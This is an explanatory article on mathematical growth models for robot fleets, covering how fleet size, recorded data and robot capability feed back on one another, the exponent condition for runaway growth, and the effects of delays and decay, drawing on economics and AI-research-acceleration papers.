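# Growth models linking robot production, fleet data and robot capability

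## The feedback loop and the quantities in it

Growth models of robot fleets are equations that relate the number of robots at work, the amount of data they record, and how well they do their jobs. Increases in each can lead to increases in the others. Engineers use the recorded data to train better control software, better software makes the robots worth buying, and the larger fleet records more data. Depending on how strong each step is, the fleet may grow faster and faster, settle to a steady percentage growth rate, or slow down. Economists and AI researchers developed most of the mathematics, mainly to study economic growth and AI software research, and it applies to robots with some changes.

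### A robot that sorts parcels

Amazon runs a fleet of warehouse robot arms, called Robin, that lift parcels from a pile with suction cups and set them on a cart. Cameras photograph the pile, software chooses where to place the cups, and a detection system registers whether the parcel arrived. The fleet produces data because every pick leaves a record of the scene, the action and the outcome. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that Robin handles up to 6 million packages a day and has handled more than 2 billion in total. Parcel handling suits this feedback loop well because success is easy to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, reports that such loops have worked best under that condition, since the robot can then label its own experience.

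The next link runs from data to capability. Amazon's engineers used past production records to build a model that predicts whether a pick will succeed. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) tested software that shifts each planned pick toward a spot with a higher predicted chance of success. Across a million picks with the new software and a million without it, missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. Both versions used a learned predictor to rank picks, so the test measured the benefit of using the records better. It did not measure the effect of adding more records.

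That requires varying the amount of experience. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) held collection time per robot fixed and varied the number of robots. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. With small fleets, the retrained software sometimes did worse than the version it started from. *Physical AI* describes another experiment, which measured training time. One robot needed about 174 minutes to reach 80% success, and four robots together needed 72.

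Capability then has to lead to demand and production. GXO Logistics, a warehouse operator, has agreed with the robot maker Apptronik on a rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years, but the number depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Claims that robots improve on the job need careful reading. Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub* reports that 45 humanoids at a mail centre in Hangzhou became 25% more efficient in under three months. The figure comes from Robotera, which builds the robots, and it compares actual throughput (over 1,500 parcels an hour) with the designed capacity (1,200). Robotera does not credit the gain to recordings from the fleet, so the case shows that robots are working in large numbers but is not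 yet evidence that they learn from the work.

The last link, from production to fleet, is a simple accounting of new robots entering service and worn-out ones leaving. Building up a fleet is also slow. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robot production could grow, points out that a developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as training ends, whereas manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even if the design were perfect.

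### Fleet, data stock and capability

The loop has three quantities. The fleet, R, is the number of robots in service at a given time. The data stock, D, is the accumulated recorded experience that engineers use to train control models, the software that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Capability, A, is how productive a robot is with its current control model. A has no natural unit, so every statement about it needs a scale, such as parcels handled per hour for the parcel robot.

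According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), a typical recording in D combines camera images with the robot's state as the robot carries out a task. In training, the model predicts the next movement, and the training program compares the prediction with the recorded movement and corrects the model. Very often a person steers the robot during the recording, which ties up a robot and an operator for every hour of data. Potter suspects that only a fraction of that data is useful.

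The fleet is therefore only one source of D, and at present often a minor one. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* describes over 100,000 hours of data that people gathered with handheld grippers and cameras, without robots. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks holds 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to the same publication: robots must do useful work before their work can yield good data, but they need a lot of data before they can do useful work.

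If, for example, a company's fleet supplies one tenth of its new data and hired people supply the rest, doubling the fleet raises the flow of new data by only 10%. The feedback loop is therefore weak until the fleet's share grows.

### Power laws, elasticities and doubling times

In a power law, one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power, called the exponent. If capability A follows a power law in the data stock D, then A = cDᵝ, where c is a constant and β is the exponent. When β is one half, four times the data gives twice the capability.

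Economists call the same thing an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. Along a power law, the elasticity is constant and equals the exponent. Along other curves it varies, which is one reason an elasticity may not hold far from where it was measured.

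*Scaling Helix*, the humanoid maker Figure's account of its own parcel-sorting tests, gives a real example. Figure trained the same model on 10 to 60 hours of human demonstrations, and handling time fell from about 6.84 to 4.31 seconds per parcel. Six times the data made the robot about 1.59 times as fast. A power law through those two endpoints has an exponent of about 0.26 (this calculation is not Figure's). Under that power law, 10% more data would raise speed by about 2.5%, and doubling the speed would take roughly fifteen times the data.

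The same test also shows why the scale of A needs to be stated. The share of parcels with the barcode placed correctly rose from 88.2% to 94.4%, which gives an elasticity of about 0.04. The failure rate fell from 11.8% to 5.6%, so if A is measured as parcels per failure, the elasticity is about 0.42. The same set of runs has therefore produced three valid values that differ by up to a factor of ten, and a customer who pays for speed would see very different returns to data from one who pays to avoid errors.

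The data-returns exponent, β, covers the link from data to capability. The production exponent, γ, covers the link from capability to production. It is the percentage rise in the rate at which each robot adds new robots, through its work or its earnings, when capability rises by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a loop with several links is the product of the elasticities along it. Here that product is the loop exponent, b. With β at 0.26 and an invented γ of 2, b is 0.52, so one percent more data raises the rate at which each robot adds new robots by about half a percent. Whether growth runs away or slows depends on how b compares with the forces that work against the loop.

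Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. It is a little over seven years at 10% annual growth and one year at 100%. Forethought estimates that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, which is growth of about 12% a year.

### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Imagine a fleet of 1,000 robots that grows to 2,000 in its first year. The table continues the series in three ways.

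| Year | Linear: 1,000 more each year | Exponential: 100% each year | Super-exponential: 100%, then 150%, 200%, 250%, 300% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 16,000 | 52,500 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 32,000 | 210,000 |

Linear growth adds the same number of robots each year, so its percentage rate falls, here from 100% to 20%. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and a constant doubling time. People often call it accelerating because it adds more robots each year than the year before. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a stricter definition, under which the rate must eventually pass every fixed level, so a rate that rises toward a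 ceiling of 30% a year would not qualify.

The three fleets would be indistinguishable after one year. Even at year two, one large order might explain the gap between 4,000 and 5,000 robots. Distinguishing exponential from super-exponential growth requires growth rates from several consecutive periods.

Some super-exponential growth is so fast that the equations reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up. If the fleet's first doubling takes one year, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on, any number of doublings takes less than two years in total. The fleet in the equations therefore passes every finite size before the end of year two. Ord recounts an early example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers speeding up the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes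 one, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

No factory can follow such a curve. In the robot version, the tenth doubling would add 512,000 robots in about 17 hours. Ord therefore treats the blow-up date as a sign of where the model must fail and something it leaves out must take over. The equations may still fit well for a good while before then. Super-exponential growth does not have to lead to a blow-up. The growth in the right-hand column of the table can continue forever, with a finite number of robots every year.

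### Two loops that look similar

Much of the recent mathematics concerns software that improves software. AI systems help with AI research, which yields better AI systems that help more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop would sustain its own acceleration if a one-unit rise in a capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% per unit, and rising. Neither number applies to robots, whose loop has to pass through factories and workplaces. The notation can also be confusing, since A in these papers usually means the efficiency of algorithms and β often means how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

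Manufacturing experience creates a different loop. As a manufacturer builds more robots, each new one costs less to make, and lower prices increase sales. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double before cost halves. The estimates are about three doublings for the economy as a whole, between one and ten for chemicals, and one for robots, though the robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest without raw data. In this loop, the people and machines that make robots get better at making them, but the robots themselves may not get better at tasks such as sorting parcels.

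The fleet-data loop would stop if every robot stood idle for a year, though AI research could continue. It would also stop if engineers kept building robots but no longer updated the control model, even though production would keep getting cheaper. The loops also have different limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that available hardware must eventually constrain the software loop, while an industrial expansion in which machines build more machines could continue until natural resources run short. The fleet-data loop needs both new hardware and something new to learn in each cycle.

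In a real company, all of this happens at the same time, so the number of robots alone is not enough to tell why a fleet grew. A fleet could double in two years because of better control models, cheaper motors or more funding from investors.

### Where the idea comes from

Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, made technological progress a by-product of production, whereas Robert Solow and others had treated it as something that arrives with time. According to *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics*, he also concluded from research on learning that people learn by solving new problems and not by repeating old ones, which is a difficulty for applying the idea to a fleet of robots that repeats the same task. Paul Romer added increasing returns in 1986. Knowledge spills over from one firm to others, output can rise more than in proportion as knowledge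 accumulates, and growth rates can therefore climb. The other half of the loop, machines making more machines, goes back further, to John von Neumann's 1930s model of a growing economy, which has no learning. In it, goods produce more of the same goods, and everything grows exponentially at the same constant percentage rate.

Existing growth models cover parts of the robot feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for growth to become super-exponential when research improves technology and output funds more research. Cunningham and colleagues include a path from capability to output to data and back to capability, but they estimate numbers only for the software loop. The closest model is in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), which describes a whole economy where each task yields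 data as a by-product and the data makes machines better at that task. In that model, automation eventually becomes very slow if the stock of machines is fixed, but output reaches infinity in finite time if the economy can also build more machines.

That is a theorem about an idealised economy. No one appears to have published a model of the complete loop fitted to data from a robot fleet. The robot experiments above each measure one or two links in the loop, on different machines and different scales of A. None follows one fleet from its recordings to the orders for new robots.

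## The exponent condition that separates runaway from slowing growth

No one has measured a robot fleet from end to end, but mathematics can still show which quantities would determine whether growth runs away or slows. The three equations below represent the whole loop. They are an illustration, and their constants don't come from a real fleet. To keep the model simple enough to solve on paper, they leave out the time engineers need to retrain a control model, any ceiling on how good a robot can get, and data from sources other than the fleet.

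### Three equations

The fleet R adds to the data stock D at the rate

dD/dt = Rᵠ

where φ is the redundancy exponent. With φ at 1, twice as many robots record twice as much useful data per day. With φ at 0.7 they record only about 62% more, because robots that do similar work see similar things.

Capability follows a power law in the data stock:

A = Dᵝ

Robots at work then lead to more robots:

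dR/dt = s·Aᵞ·R¹⁻ᶿ

Here s is a constant that sets the overall pace of production. Dividing both sides of the production equation by R gives the fleet's growth rate, s·Aᵞ/Rᶿ. Higher capability raises this rate, and a larger fleet lowers it by an amount that depends on the crowding exponent, θ. With θ at 0.5, a fleet four times as large grows at half the percentage rate if capability is unchanged. With θ at 0, fleet size does not affect the growth rate.

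Since A equals Dᵝ, the term Aᵞ equals Dᵇ, where the loop exponent b is β times γ. The two exponents β and γ affect growth only through this product. A company whose robots learn slowly from data (β of 0.1) but whose customers respond strongly to improvement (γ of 3) has the same loop exponent as one with β of 0.3 and γ of 1.

### Solving the model

The fleet and the data stock both change over time, and each depends on the other. Dividing the production equation by the data equation removes time and leaves the number of robots added per unit of new data:

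dR/dD = s·Dᵇ·R¹⁻ᶿ⁻ᵠ

Collecting the R terms on one side and integrating gives

Rᶿ⁺ᵠ/(θ + φ) = s·D¹⁺ᵇ/(1 + b) + constant

The constant depends on the starting fleet and the starting data stock, and it matters less and less as they grow. In the long run, Rᶿ⁺ᵠ is therefore proportional to D¹⁺ᵇ. Substituting this into the data equation leaves an equation for the data stock alone. Its rate of increase is proportional to Dʳ, where

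r = φ(1 + b)/(θ + φ)

According to Ord, growth in an equation of this kind is linear at r = 0, quadratic at r = ½ and exponential at r = 1. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the curve goes to infinity in finite time.

For r to exceed 1, φ(1 + b) must be larger than θ + φ. Subtracting φ from both sides leaves φb > θ, the condition for runaway growth.

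| Condition | Long-run growth of the fleet |
|---|---|
| φb > θ | The percentage rate keeps rising, and the equations blow up in finite time |
| φb = θ | Exponential, at a constant percentage rate |
| φb < θ | A power of time, with exponent (1 + b)/(θ − φb); the percentage rate falls toward zero |

The condition can be derived by following a 1% rise in the data stock through one turn of the loop. Each robot adds new robots at a rate b percent higher, so the fleet can grow b/θ percent larger before crowding cancels the improvement. The larger fleet records φb/θ percent more data. If φb/θ is greater than 1, the next turn starts with a larger percentage increase in data than this one did.

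*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, by the economist Chad Jones (2026), includes a proof that covers this case. It considers an economy in which machines help to produce ideas and ideas help to produce machines, both with diminishing returns. Each direction of the loop has an amplification factor that accounts for those returns, and growth blows up if the product of the two factors exceeds one. With robots in place of machines and data in place of ideas, the factors are b/θ and φ, so the condition is again φb > θ. An earlier paper by Jones and two co-authors stated the result with a faulty proof. The economist Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and Jones later asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a simpler derivation, which he published with his prompts.

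The condition describes long-run growth, and a fleet's early growth can follow the opposite trend. For example, a company with b = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and φ = 1 fails the condition. If its fleet is growing at 50% a year and its data stock, which started from almost nothing, is growing at 200%, the new data pushes the fleet's growth rate up by 60% a year (0.3 × 200), while crowding pushes it down by only 25% (0.5 × 50). The growth rate therefore rises at first. Once the data stock is large, it grows only slightly faster than the fleet, so crowding outweighs the effect of new data and the growth rate falls.

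For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models AI systems that speed up AI research, counts growth as an explosion only if the growth rate keeps rising as the technology improves without limit. A temporary rise is not enough. An investor who sees three years of accelerating robot sales cannot tell from the sales figures alone whether the growth rate would keep rising in this way.

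### Growth with and without crowding

If θ is 0, any positive loop exponent passes the test, even 0.01. Setting θ to 0 assumes that each robot adds new robots at a rate that does not depend on fleet size, so the fleet grows exponentially even if the robots never improve. Any improvement that continues as data accumulates then makes growth faster than exponential.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the same situation for a whole economy in which machines can do all human work. In its simplest model, productivity is the number of machines that one machine can build per year. The number of machines grows exponentially if productivity stays fixed and super-exponentially if it rises. Productivity in that model rises at a steady rate set by outside factors, so the number of machines never reaches infinity at a finite date. In the fleet-data loop, productivity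 also depends on the number of robots, and this feedback produces the blow-up.

Growth also blows up in Farboodi and colleagues' model of an economy that can build more machines, even if extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and the machines wear out quickly. A low β is therefore not enough to rule out runaway growth in a model without crowding. Anyone who objects to the prediction of runaway growth has to argue that crowding exists or that the growth would take too long to matter.

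Even weak crowding can remove super-exponential growth. Trammell and Korinek add land, which is in fixed supply, and give it a 5% share of output. Doubling machines and workers then raises output by 93% instead of 100%. With steady technological progress, the economy grows exponentially, though at 20 times the rate of that progress. In the robot model, a 5% land share corresponds to θ = 0.05. Because robots in that model also raise their own productivity, growth would still run away if φb were above 0.05.

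That condition is easy to meet, and Trammell and Korinek think natural resources are unlikely to impose a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future. They put the current resource share below 5%. But that figure is for a whole economy, which can move its machines to whatever work remains. A company that sells only parcel-sorting robots will run out of sorting centres long before the economy runs out of land, so its θ could be many times higher. The same robots could therefore fail the test as one company's product but pass it as part of a general-purpose workforce.

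### When customers decide the size of the fleet

In the production equation, each robot adds to the supply of new ones. For many robots sold today, it is more natural to assume that customer demand determines the size of the fleet and that manufacturers can meet that demand. The fleet is then proportional to Aᵋ, where A is capability and ε is the percentage increase in the number of robots customers want when capability rises by 1%. If ε is 2, a 10% rise in capability makes customers want 21% more robots.

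Since A equals Dᵝ, the fleet is proportional to D raised to the power βε, and the flow of new data is proportional to D raised to the power φβε. Growth blows up if φβε is greater than 1. If β is 0.2 and φ is 1, ε has to be above 5 for that to happen. If ε is 3 instead, the fleet grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1.5, so a fleet that took four years to reach its present size takes about two and a half more years to double.

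The conditions φβε > 1 and φb > θ are the same test. If a fixed fraction δ of robots wears out each year, the fleet in the production equation stops growing when s·Aᵞ/Rᶿ falls to δ. At that point R is proportional to A raised to the power γ/θ, so the demand elasticity ε is γ/θ, and substituting this into φβε > 1 gives φb > θ. Commercially, θ is low relative to γ in a deep market, where improving the robots quickly brings in many new buyers, and high in a market that is nearly full.

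Human population once grew in a similar way. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) found that over roughly a million years, the population's growth rate was about proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, technology limits how many people can live at any time, much as capability limits how many robots customers want. More people have more ideas, which raises the limit, so the population can grow hyperbolically over the long run even though technology limits it at every moment.

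*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) reports that the human population followed a hyperbolic trend for a very long time, until about 1970. Technology kept improving after that but no longer sped up population growth. Demand for robots could change in the same way, with ε high while robots enter new kinds of work and low once they are widespread there. A test that uses today's ε would not detect this change.

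### How long a runaway would take

A fleet that passes the test may still take a long time to show it. Without crowding, the fleet's growth rate g is proportional to Dᵇ, so it rises by b percent whenever the data stock rises by one percent. Along the long-run path, the data stock grows at φ/(1 + b) times the rate of the fleet. Combining these facts gives the time from the start until blow-up:

T = (1 + b)/(φ·b·g)

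Here g is the initial growth rate, measured continuously. For a fleet with a doubling time of one year, it is 0.69 per year. T can be checked against Kendiukhov's simpler model, in which a single quantity increases in proportion to its own nth power. His formula gives the remaining time as 1/[(n − 1) × current growth rate]. Setting n to 1 + b and using the growth rate of the data stock gives the same T.

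The table assumes that φ is 1 and that the fleet's doubling time is one year at the start.

| Loop exponent b | Years until blow-up | Fleet doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years until the fleet is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never | 10.0 |
| 0.03 | 50 | 34 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 11 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

At b = 0.03, the fleet formally reaches infinite size in finite time, but this has almost no practical meaning. The fleet would have to double 34 times, from 1,000 robots to about 20 trillion, before its growth rate doubled. This feedback shortens the time to the first thousandfold increase by only about 10% compared with no feedback.

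At b = 0.1 the effect is plausible but slow. The growth rate takes about eight years to double, by which time 1,000 robots have become two million. The exponent has to be around 0.3 before the loop makes a substantial difference to growth within a normal planning period. The size of b therefore matters at least as much as whether it meets the condition for runaway growth.

The dates are also very sensitive to the other inputs. T is inversely proportional to the starting growth rate. *The Industrial Explosion* put the most recent doubling time of the world's robots at six years, and at that pace b = 0.1 gives 95 years instead of 16. Halving φ doubles T. In Figure's parcel tests, β was 0.04 when capability meant correct barcodes and 0.42 when it meant parcels per failure. With γ at 1 and a one-year doubling time, the blow-up is 38 years away for the lower β and 5 years away for the higher one.

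The formula also assumes that the data stock is already growing in step with the fleet. If a company instead starts with a large stock of recordings that people made with handheld grippers, its robots add proportionally little to that stock at first. The blow-up then comes later than the formula gives for the same starting growth rate.

Crowding delays the blow-up because it replaces φb in the formula with φb − θ, the margin by which the fleet meets the condition for runaway growth. With b at 0.3 and φ at 1, a crowding exponent θ of 0.05 moves the blow-up from 6 years to about 7.5, and a θ of 0.2 moves it to about 19.

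Exponential growth requires this margin to be exactly zero, which is why economists call it a knife-edge case. But a fleet with a small positive or negative margin can look exponential for years. For example, two fleets could both start with b at 0.3, φ at 1 and a doubling time of 12 months, but one has θ at 0.2, so its growth accelerates toward blow-up, while the other has θ at 0.4, so its growth keeps slowing. After a year, their doubling times are 11.4 and 12.6 months, too close to tell the fleets apart reliably. After five years, the accelerating fleet is 56 times its original size and the slowing one 22 times, compared with 32 times for exact exponential growth. By then the two would be easy to tell apart, if nothing else had changed.

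### Wear-out, data decay and a critical size

Robots wear out, and old recordings lose value when the products, workplaces or machines change. If a fraction δ of the robots and a fraction μ of the data disappear each year, the equations become

dR/dt = s·Dᵇ·R¹⁻ᶿ − δR

dD/dt = Rᵠ − μD

Published models of data feedback differ in whether they include this kind of decay. Farboodi and colleagues assume that data lasts forever and list this among the reasons for the growth explosion in their model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes decay in a model of competing AI companies. A company's useful data grows with the number of requests it serves, but part of it goes out of date each period as users begin to ask for different things. Similarly, a robot maker that redesigned its gripper would lose some of the value of its old recordings. The 2026 model also has a threshold,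 but this one separates a stable market with several companies from one in which the leader takes everything.

The losses do not change the exponent condition for runaway growth. Each loss is a fixed percentage per year, while the growth rate of a fleet in runaway growth eventually exceeds any fixed percentage. Jones makes this argument about machine wear and finds the same threshold with or without wear.

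Losses do matter at the start, however. Setting both equations to zero gives a fleet size at which new robots exactly replace worn-out ones and new data exactly replaces old data:

R raised to the power (φb − θ) = δ·μᵇ/s

If the fleet meets the condition for runaway growth, this balance is unstable. A somewhat larger fleet, with data to match, grows and eventually runs away, while a somewhat smaller one shrinks to zero. The balance is therefore a critical starting size. The threshold depends on robots and data together, so a company with a small fleet can still cross it by starting with enough recordings. This would be a reason to pay people to collect data at a loss.

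If φb is below θ, the same balance is stable, so the fleet grows or shrinks toward that size and levels off. Without losses, it would have grown forever at a falling rate.

The critical size can be extremely sensitive to how long robots last. With φ = 1, b = 0.1 and no crowding, if the critical size is 10,000 robots when 10% of them wear out each year, it rises to about 10 million when 20% do, because doubling the wear-out rate δ multiplies it by 2¹⁰. Doubling the rate at which data goes out of date only doubles the critical size. In this model, a company with a weak feedback loop would therefore gain far more from sturdier robots than from longer-lasting data.

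Jones's economy has no critical size, because its ideas never decay. Ideas keep accumulating until growth picks up again, however few machines remain. The robot model also has no critical size if there is some crowding and the data lasts forever, because a small fleet then has room to grow. Without crowding, wear-out alone is enough to create a critical size, because a fleet that shrinks too fast can disappear before it has recorded enough data to recover.

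### Several loops at once

A real fleet also benefits from cheaper manufacturing, which the model can include with another exponent, m. Suppose the rate of production rises by m percent when the total number of robots ever built rises by one percent. If no robot has retired, that total equals the fleet, so the extra term is Rᵐ, which offsets part of the crowding. The condition becomes φb + m > θ. If φb and m are both 0.2 and θ is 0.3, neither the data loop nor the manufacturing loop would run away alone, but together they do.

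Davidson and colleagues derive a condition of this type for an economy with many linked research sectors. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the technological loop, progress or automation in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Returns diminish because new ideas get harder to find, which corresponds to crowding in the robot model.

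Ord works through the simplest case, with one sector and AI systems that can do research as well as people. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Software efficiency then improves at a rate proportional to its current level raised to a power. That power is 1 plus the return to adding researchers, minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Efficiency blows up if the return to adding researchers is larger than the rate at which ideas get harder to find. As in the robot model, the result depends on the difference between two exponents, and the size of the economy or the number of computers affects only the timing.

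Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, it reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not prevent the singularity as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough. The six-year figure depends on parameters for software and should not be applied to robots, where each turn of the loop involves building machines. The more useful lesson for robots is that when the main loop is close to its threshold, a modest contribution from other sectors can determine whether growth runs away or slows.

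Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* draws on mathematics by two of the same economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, to estimate the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself. Its rough estimates, which are judgements rather than measurements, are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It considers acceleration more likely still when all three loops can operate. Chip production, which has the highest odds, is the closest of the three to robot manufacturing because it also turns output into more physical machines.

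Feedback loops can be added together only if one can make up for another. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems have to become able to do more kinds of research task and get more work out of each unit of computing power, and neither improvement can replace the other. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while a wider range of tasks without better efficiency spreads the same computing power more thinly. Each kind of improvement has its own rate of return. Growth runs away only if both returns exceed one, and the lower return determines how growth behaves.

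Capability A in the robot model has the same weakness, because it combines the range of jobs a robot can do and its speed at each job in a single number. If recordings from a warehouse make robots faster at sorting but do not help them learn anything else, a β measured on sorting speed will overstate the strength of the loop.

Tadepalli's estimates also show that a point estimate near the threshold settles little. His central values, 3.45 for the return on range and 1.07 for the return on efficiency, are both above the threshold of one. But the uncertainty around each extends well below that, and an explosion occurs in only 49% of his simulations. Knowing only the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

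## Delays, ceilings and forms of acceleration without blow-up

The condition φb > θ relies on the simplifying assumptions that capability follows a power law forever and that every new recording improves every robot at once. Ord dropped such assumptions in models of AI systems that help with AI research. He found that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity, and that this outcome is much more common than the power-law equations imply.

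### The test for blow-up

Ord considers any quantity whose rate of increase depends only on its current level, so that dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. At level A, a gain of one unit takes about 1/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the blow-up:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at that date; otherwise, A is finite at every date, however fast it grows.

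With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the integral equals 1, so A blows up after one year. With f(A) = A, which gives ordinary exponential growth, the integral is infinite and A never blows up. The function A·log A grows faster than A but more slowly than A². With this function, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, but the integral is still infinite, so there is no blow-up. The solution is A₀ raised to the power eᵗ, a double exponential. Starting from 10, A is about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

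This middle zone is narrow, since raising the logarithm to the power 1.1 brings the blow-up back. Ord thinks A·log A is plausible when two effects multiply, for example when the number of researchers grows and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number.

The integral runs to infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot show whether it is finite. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Like the earlier fleet whose growth rate rose by 50 percentage points a year, it would never blow up if the pattern continued. A robot maker whose sales grew this way could not conclude that its growth was hyperbolic.

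### Robots that learn with the logarithm of their data

A robot fleet would follow Ord's middle case if capability rose with the logarithm of the data stock, so that each tenfold increase in data added the same amount of capability. Suppose that A = log D, γ is 1 and there is no crowding. Dividing the production equation by the data equation, as before, gives

dR/dD = s·log D·R¹⁻ᵠ

In the long run, Rᵠ is then proportional to D·log D. Since dD/dt = Rᵠ, the data stock D grows double exponentially.

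If a company has 10,000 hours of recordings and a fleet that initially doubles in a year, and A scales with the natural logarithm of the hours, the growth rate takes about ten years to double and about ten more to double again. At 10,000 hours, the elasticity of capability with respect to data is about 0.11. An engineer who measured that value and assumed a power law would calculate a blow-up in about 15 years. The two curves agree at the point of measurement and differ only later, because the logarithm's elasticity keeps falling and is half as large at 100 million hours.

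If γ is above 1, the growth rate depends on the logarithm raised to a power greater than 1, and the fleet blows up. If γ is one half, the growth rate eventually rises by the same number of percentage points each year, as in Ord's monthly example. Any crowding eventually slows the fleet's growth, because the falling elasticity must become too small to offset the crowding.

### Why blow-up needs ever-shorter loops

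In the equations so far, every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, engineers have to collect recordings, train a model and install it before the robots improve. Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time, a term biologists use for population growth and physicists use for nuclear chain reactions.

If every turn takes the same time, only finitely many turns fit before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount to a finite level, so blow-up is impossible. The rule f(A) = A² would produce a hyperbola in continuous time, but it produces a double exponential when the system applies it once per turn.

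Blow-up therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Turns that halve in length meet it, as in Solomonoff's example. If the turns last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, they take infinitely long in total, even though each is shorter than the last. Ord proves that blow-up occurs exactly when the turns fit into a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. A fixed gain per turn is enough if the turns shorten fast enough, but even enormous gains do not produce blow-up if the turns shorten too slowly.

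For robots, suppose production depends on data from a fixed time τ earlier:

dR/dt = s·D(t − τ)ᵇ·R¹⁻ᶿ

During the first interval of length τ, the robots run on models trained on recordings from before the start. Those recordings are finite, so the growth rate has a finite upper limit and the fleet ends the interval at a finite size. The recordings the fleet made during the interval are also finite, and they limit the growth rate in the next one. The same argument applies to each later interval, so the fleet is finite at every date, for any value of b. But the delay has to apply to every feedback loop that could cause blow-up by itself. If manufacturing experience raised production immediately, and its exponent m were larger than θ, the equations would still blow up.

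A fixed delay prevents blow-up, but growth is still rapid. The table compares two fleets with b = 0.3, φ = 1, no crowding and the same initial growth rate. New data improves the robots continuously in the first fleet, while engineers install a new control model once a year in the second, using all the data recorded up to that day. Both columns are illustrative calculations.

| Year | Fleet with continuous updates (start = 1) | Fleet with yearly updates (start = 1) |
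|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 17 | 12 |
| 4 | 84 | 44 |
| 5 | 1,060 | 250 |
| 6 | 1.1 million | 3,400 |
| 7 | Blow-up at 6.25 years | 516,000 |
| 8 | – | 48 trillion |

With yearly updates, a company that started with 1,000 robots would have about 500 million after seven years and 48 quadrillion after eight. The delay postpones the absurd result by less than two years. The equation doesn't limit how many robots one robot can add between updates, so something else, such as crowding or the pace of factory construction, has to stop the growth.

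The yearly fleet also shows why Ord insists on measuring generation time separately from doubling time. In the eighth year the fleet doubles about every two weeks, although one turn of the loop still takes a year. A doubling time that shrinks toward zero is evidence of super-exponential growth, but a blow-up is possible only if the generation time shrinks.

### How long one turn takes

Experiments with robot fleets show how long the software steps take. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes a system in which robots send recordings to a central server and receive updated models while they work. The training times given earlier, 174 minutes with one robot and 72 with four, come from this system. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 robots to improve one model on eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea. The model reached an average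 success rate of 95%, and they report that the procedure typically needs only a few hours of robot work.

| Step | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 2–3 minutes to pack a phone; one labelled recording per robot about every 4 minutes | *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
| Collecting and training, at the same time | 3 hours with up to 10 robots; just under 7 working hours with 96 | *SOP*; *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
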